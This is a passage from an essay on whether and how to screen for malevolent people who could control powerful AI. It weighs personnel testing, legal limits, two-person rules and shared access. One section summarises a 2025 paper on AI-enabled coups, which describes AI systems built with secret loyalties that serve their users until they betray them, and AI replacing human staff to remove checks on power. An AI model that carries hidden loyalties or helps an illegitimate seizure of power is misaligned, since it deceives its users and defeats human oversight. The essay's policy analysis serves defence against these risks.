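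The board also feared that heavy screening would drive good scientists into other fields or other countries, leaving fewer people to develop vaccines. Such screening might even increase the danger by isolating those who stayed. The board preferred to strengthen the existing checks for crime and links to terrorism, and to encourage laboratory heads to know their staff well enough to notice when something was wrong.

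The National Research Council reached similar conclusions later that year. It reported that only 192 of 31,349 applications for access to dangerous germs had failed the government's check, and that 22 of the 58 people who appealed had won. It found good evidence that "integrity tests", which ask about honesty and past misconduct, predict workplace problems such as theft and absenteeism. But no research linked their results to the kinds of betrayal that matter for national security, and someone willing to steal from an employer might still be unwilling to steal anthrax for a terrorist.

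Terrorists are not usually psychopaths either. The Council cites a review which found that mental illness was no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. Terrorists tend to care about a cause and the people who share it, and some will die for them. A test based on dark traits could therefore miss a zealot. But his file might contain warning signs, such as membership in a violent group or threats against people who disagreed with him.

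In 2011, a panel of behavioural experts gave a less discouraging account of the Ivins case. They concluded that his long history of psychiatric trouble should have kept him from the work, and that the Army could have learned of it from records that nobody had properly followed up. If the panel was right, the Army failed to use existing information, and a new personality test might have added little. However, the panel knew what the FBI believed he had done, which makes warning signs easier to recognise.

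The Council is more hopeful about measures taken after hiring. Few people who attack or betray their workplace do so on impulse, and many give signs beforehand. Colleagues are more likely to notice these signs if they have had some training, and more likely to report them if a report won't ruin an innocent person. The American airline pilots' union has a committee of volunteers who talk privately to pilots whose colleagues are worried about them. The committee keeps no written records and is independent of management. This seems a good way to help a pilot who is drinking or grieving, but it would be much less useful against a calculating person who gives colleagues no cause for concern.

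### What happened when dangerous patients left

Excluding a person for what he might do means predicting his behaviour, and psychiatrists have long had to make similar predictions. The most famous test of their accuracy was an accidental result of *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966). Johnnie Baxstrom was in prison in New York for assault when a doctor certified him insane. When his sentence ended, the state kept him in a secure hospital run by its prison department, without the hearing before a jury that it offered other people it wanted to confine. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional, and New York had to move 967 patients in the same position to ordinary mental hospitals.

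Many staff there expected violence. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for *Careers of the Criminally Insane* (1974) and found much less of it than the state had prepared for. About 20% assaulted someone during the next four years, and fewer than 3% had to return to a secure hospital. In a related study of 121 patients who later lived in the community, nine were convicted of a crime over an average of two and a half years, and only one of those crimes was violent.

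These patients were mostly middle-aged and had spent many years in hospital, so some may have been dangerous when they arrived. New York also hadn't carefully reassessed each of them. The case is therefore better evidence that people can stay labelled dangerous after they no longer are than that psychiatrists can't predict violence. But the American Psychiatric Association itself told the Supreme Court in 1983 that two out of three psychiatric predictions of long-term dangerousness were wrong. Newer methods do better than chance, but they rely heavily on a history of violence, which a candidate to run an AI company probably doesn't have.

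People learned that the state was wrong about the Baxstrom patients only because a court released them. When a personality test wrongly rejects a candidate, she never gets the job, so nobody learns that she would have done it well. But if a malevolent candidate passes and causes a scandal, the mistake becomes public. A board that learns only from the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to keep making its test stricter.

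### What AI companies check

AI companies mainly vet their staff to stop theft and spying. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that leading technology companies, including Google and OpenAI, had tightened their checks on staff because they feared Chinese espionage. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to check the background of anyone who might gain access to an unreleased model's weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect such weights from people inside and outside the company.

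Companies also limit what a trusted employee can do. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that access to the weights of its most capable models required a second person's approval, and that it had limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Model weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft. These measures might have stopped the well-meaning leaker, who would have passed almost any character screening. But under its security standard at the time, Anthropic did not commit to stopping sophisticated insiders.

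None of these measures tests anyone for sadism or callousness, and they apply mostly to employees. The indifferent executive appoints the head of security and can probably overrule him, and no company can vet the sadist, because he leads a country. The people who could do the most harm with a powerful AI system therefore face the least scrutiny. Shareholders could insist on thoroughly vetting candidates for chief executive, but a founder who controls most of the votes can refuse.

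### Diagnosis at a distance and the law on testing

In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was psychologically fit to be president. About 2,400 replied, and 1,189 of them said he wasn't. Some diagnosed him in detail, although they had never met him. Goldwater lost the election, sued the magazine for libel and won.

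The American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater rule in 1973. Under the rule, a psychiatrist may explain psychiatric matters in general, but shouldn't give a professional opinion on a public figure without having examined the person and received permission to speak. The rule binds only the association's members. Its critics argue that psychiatrists may have a duty to warn the public, and that years of speeches and decisions can reveal more than an hour's interview. A skilled liar can indeed deceive an interviewer. But political opinions also affect how people interpret a politician's behaviour, and a diagnosis makes that interpretation look like a medical finding.

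Researchers who study malevolent actors aren't usually psychiatrists, but they have good reason to follow a similar rule. Readers can check a report that a leader has imprisoned his critics' families. Adding that he is a psychopath makes the report harder to check and easier to dismiss as an insult.

Employment law also limits testing. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can't require a medical examination until it has made a job offer, and then only if everyone entering the same kind of job has to take it. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory was a medical examination and that the company had broken the law by using it to decide on promotions. Psychologists use the Inventory, a questionnaire, to detect mental disorders, and employers often use it to select police officers and nuclear plant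 staff. A questionnaire about ordinary attitudes might not count as medical, but one that claimed to identify psychopaths probably would. Another American law bars most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants.

A board can avoid much of this trouble by asking about conduct, such as whether a candidate punished subordinates who brought her bad news. Former subordinates' answers are relevant to the job whatever caused her behaviour, and they might identify an indifferent executive better than a questionnaire would.

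Governments can use a diagnosis in much more dangerous ways. Soviet psychiatrists declared political dissidents insane. General Pyotr Grigorenko, who had defended the rights of the Crimean Tatars, spent about five years in psychiatric hospitals. When he reached the United States, he asked American psychiatrists to examine him, and they found no mental illness. An official test for malevolence would appeal to such a government, especially if people believed that nobody could fake the results. A zealot in power would easily believe that all his opponents had failed the test.

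### Acting firmly without demonising

Nguyen, Althaus and Harris oppose demonising malevolent people but would still remove them from power. In *What is malevolence?*, they argue that compassion doesn't require trust, in reply to people who hesitate to suspect anyone of malevolence because it seems unkind.

They also think that demonising people makes malevolence harder to detect. If people take "malevolent" to mean "monster", a colleague who notices worrying behaviour in a man who plainly loves his children will be slow to consider that he might be malevolent. People also become less willing to admit their own darker motives. Some people with such motives want help, and they may find it easier to improve with a therapist who respects them. Others report having fooled their therapists, which is a reason not to treat therapy as proof of change.

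This is sensible advice for a board or a group of colleagues. The nuclear programme shows how an institution can follow it, by making suspensions temporary, giving written reasons and offering a chance of reinstatement. But following it doesn't make a mistaken label harmless, because a false alarm can still end someone's career, even if the board treats them kindly.

### Supposing every man a knave

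In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed a maxim of political writers that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" who pursues only his private interest. Hume found it strange that the maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. He explained that people are more honest in private life than when they act for a party. A man who would be ashamed to cheat his neighbour may cheat a rival party without shame, because his own party will approve.

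The maxim makes it unnecessary to diagnose officials. Requiring a second signature before any official can spend public money helps protect the treasury from a thief, and also from an honest man who has convinced himself that his cause needs the money. Althaus and Baumann accept that many of the best measures against malevolent leaders may be limits of this kind that already exist, namely democracy, the separation of powers, and checks and balances.

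Advanced AI could weaken those checks. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which it could let someone seize a country without the many human helpers a coup has always needed:

- A head of state or chief executive could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would serve their official users until the moment came to betray them.
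- A few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design.

To counter these dangers, they recommend that AI systems refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Outside experts should inspect the systems for secret loyalties, and companies should keep records of how their own staff use the most powerful models. Developers should share access to these models, and information about them, with several independent bodies so that no small group has them to itself. Governments should buy AI from more than one supplier, and military AI should be designed to follow the law as well as orders.

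These rules don't require anyone to decide whether a chief executive is sadistic, fanatical, or decent but overconfident. They are also easier to agree on early, before anyone knows who will be able to benefit from breaking them. A company might resent an inspection of its founder's character, but it has less reason to object to an inspection that its rivals also face.

At least one developer has since adopted part of this approach. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The aim is to restore the check on power that disappears when machines replace soldiers. Whether this works depends on how well the model's training carries over to new situations, which is often poorly, and on whether anyone can retrain the model in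 secret.

### Two keys are better than a good test

Dividing power can achieve more than testing. Suppose again that 3% of people are malevolent. If two people chosen at random must both approve a dangerous action, the chance that both are malevolent is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%. That is about an eighth of the 0.7% chance that a single person in charge was malevolent after the imagined test, with no faking. Testing both people as well would reduce the chance to about one in 21,000.

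The calculation assumes that the two people are independent, which they often aren't. If the sadist appoints the other keyholder, he will choose someone like himself or someone who is afraid of him. Two developers in the same race may both want to skip the safety tests because they have the same bonus at stake. In a group of zealots, adding more keys makes no difference. The keyholders therefore need different employers and interests, and preferably different politics.

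A second key also gives each person a veto, and the chance that at least one of two people is malevolent is about 6%, twice the chance for one person. When the safe course is to act, such as shutting down an AI system that is out of control, either person should be able to do it alone. Both should have to agree to release a system or turn off its safeguards.

Sharing access to AI involves a similar choice. Several independent groups with the same powerful model can keep one another from taking over. But if each of 100 recipients has a 3% chance of being malevolent, there is a 95% chance that at least one is. That matters little if the main danger is one group dominating the others, since the others can resist, but it matters a great deal if a single user could start a pandemic. The well-meaning leaker who gives the model to everybody considers only the danger of domination. Davidson and his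 colleagues avoid this mistake by proposing to share access with chosen institutions, but someone has to choose them, which again requires some screening.

### Do rules for knaves make people worse?

In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), the Swiss economist Bruno Frey challenged Hume's maxim, arguing that people who do the right thing willingly may stop if the law treats them as cheats. Part of his evidence was that people seemed to evade less tax in Swiss cantons that gave citizens more direct say over public decisions. Cantons differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive.

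Two other studies support the idea. Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss region whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, and about 51% said yes. When the researchers also offered money, only about 25% did. In Israel, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the fines ended. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting apparently came to see the fine as a price for being late.

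The same could happen at an AI laboratory. An engineer who reports dangers because she cares about them might stop if managers monitor her every message and reward her only for completing checklists. Employees who feel suspected may also be less willing to report on one another, and such reports are among the best defences against insider threats.

But Frey's objection is weaker against some rules than others. Both studies concern money, which can turn a duty into a purchase. A two-person rule involves no money, and pilots and bank staff work under such rules without seeming to feel insulted. It probably helps that the rule applies to everyone, including the boss. The objection may be stronger against screening, which singles people out. The National Research Council raises the concern that applicants who find a screening process unfair could become disgruntled, and so more likely to do what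 the process was meant to prevent, though the Council found no clear evidence that this happens.

Frey's argument also depends on most people having good motives that they could lose. It is a good reason to let laboratory staff manage their daily work without constant checks, but it only weakly supports letting one person control an AGI, because a single bad leader could do more harm than everyone else's goodwill could make up for.

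### Someone still holds the keys

However carefully people divide power, someone has to write the rules, inspect the models and decide who may inspect them. An inspector who checks models for secret loyalties is well placed to plant one. A government agency with the authority to stop any AI project could close every project except its own leader's and so help him take over. Rules also need people who will enforce them even when that is dangerous, and the Soviet constitution didn't protect Stalin's victims.

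One answer is to have the watchers watch one another, as when courts, parliaments and newspapers each expose the others' abuses. This works better with many watchers, and it can fail if they all depend on the same AI system. Another is to screen the few people whose positions can't be divided any further. The objections to testing are somewhat weaker here, because a country might have only 50 such posts. It could pay for a thorough investigation of each candidate, and someone wrongly flagged would lose an extraordinary privilege rather than an ordinary living.

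Independent investigators could look for documented cruelty, threats and retaliation against critics. They could give the candidate a chance to reply and set a time after which old misconduct no longer counts. A false answer would be easier to expose than on a questionnaire. But the investigation would still miss a patient person who had hidden such conduct or never had occasion for it, so it could not replace the second key.

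The table sets out what happens when an institution acts on each definition, with ideological fanaticism in a row of its own.

| Definition | Evidence needed | Who is missed | Who is wrongly caught | Ease of abuse | Policies it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-based | Statements, plans, and harm done at a cost to oneself | The indifferent executive, the proud racer, and a sadist who hides his wishes | People who were joking, or whose enemies misread them | Moderate: accusers can invent motives, but courts can demand proof | Criminal law, investigation of threats, bans on users who plan harm |
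| Trait-based | Tests, reports from colleagues, records of past conduct | Good liars, selfless zealots, the leaker | Harmless people with high scores; about four flags in five in the example | High: a diagnosis looks scientific and is hard to disprove | Background checks for a few very powerful posts, research on better tests |
| Ideological fanaticism | Public statements, membership of violent groups, willingness to use any means | Fanatics who keep quiet, plain conquerors, the indifferent executive | Devout or radical people who reject violence | Very high: governments already call their opponents extremists | Protection of free debate, checks for links to violence, security against theft |
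| Effect-based | Estimates of what a person is likely to do in a given post | People whose danger depends on conditions that nobody foresaw | Ambitious, clumsy or unlucky people, if the word "malevolent" sticks to them | High if it labels people, lower if it only ranks risks | Reliability programmes, safety tests, outside approval before release |
| Structural | Studies of incentives, competition and who can overrule whom | A cruel person who gets round the rules or controls those who enforce them | Nobody by name, though honest people bear the cost of the rules | Lower for individuals, but a regulator can gain too much power | Two-person rules, inspections, shared access, laws that bind all competitors |
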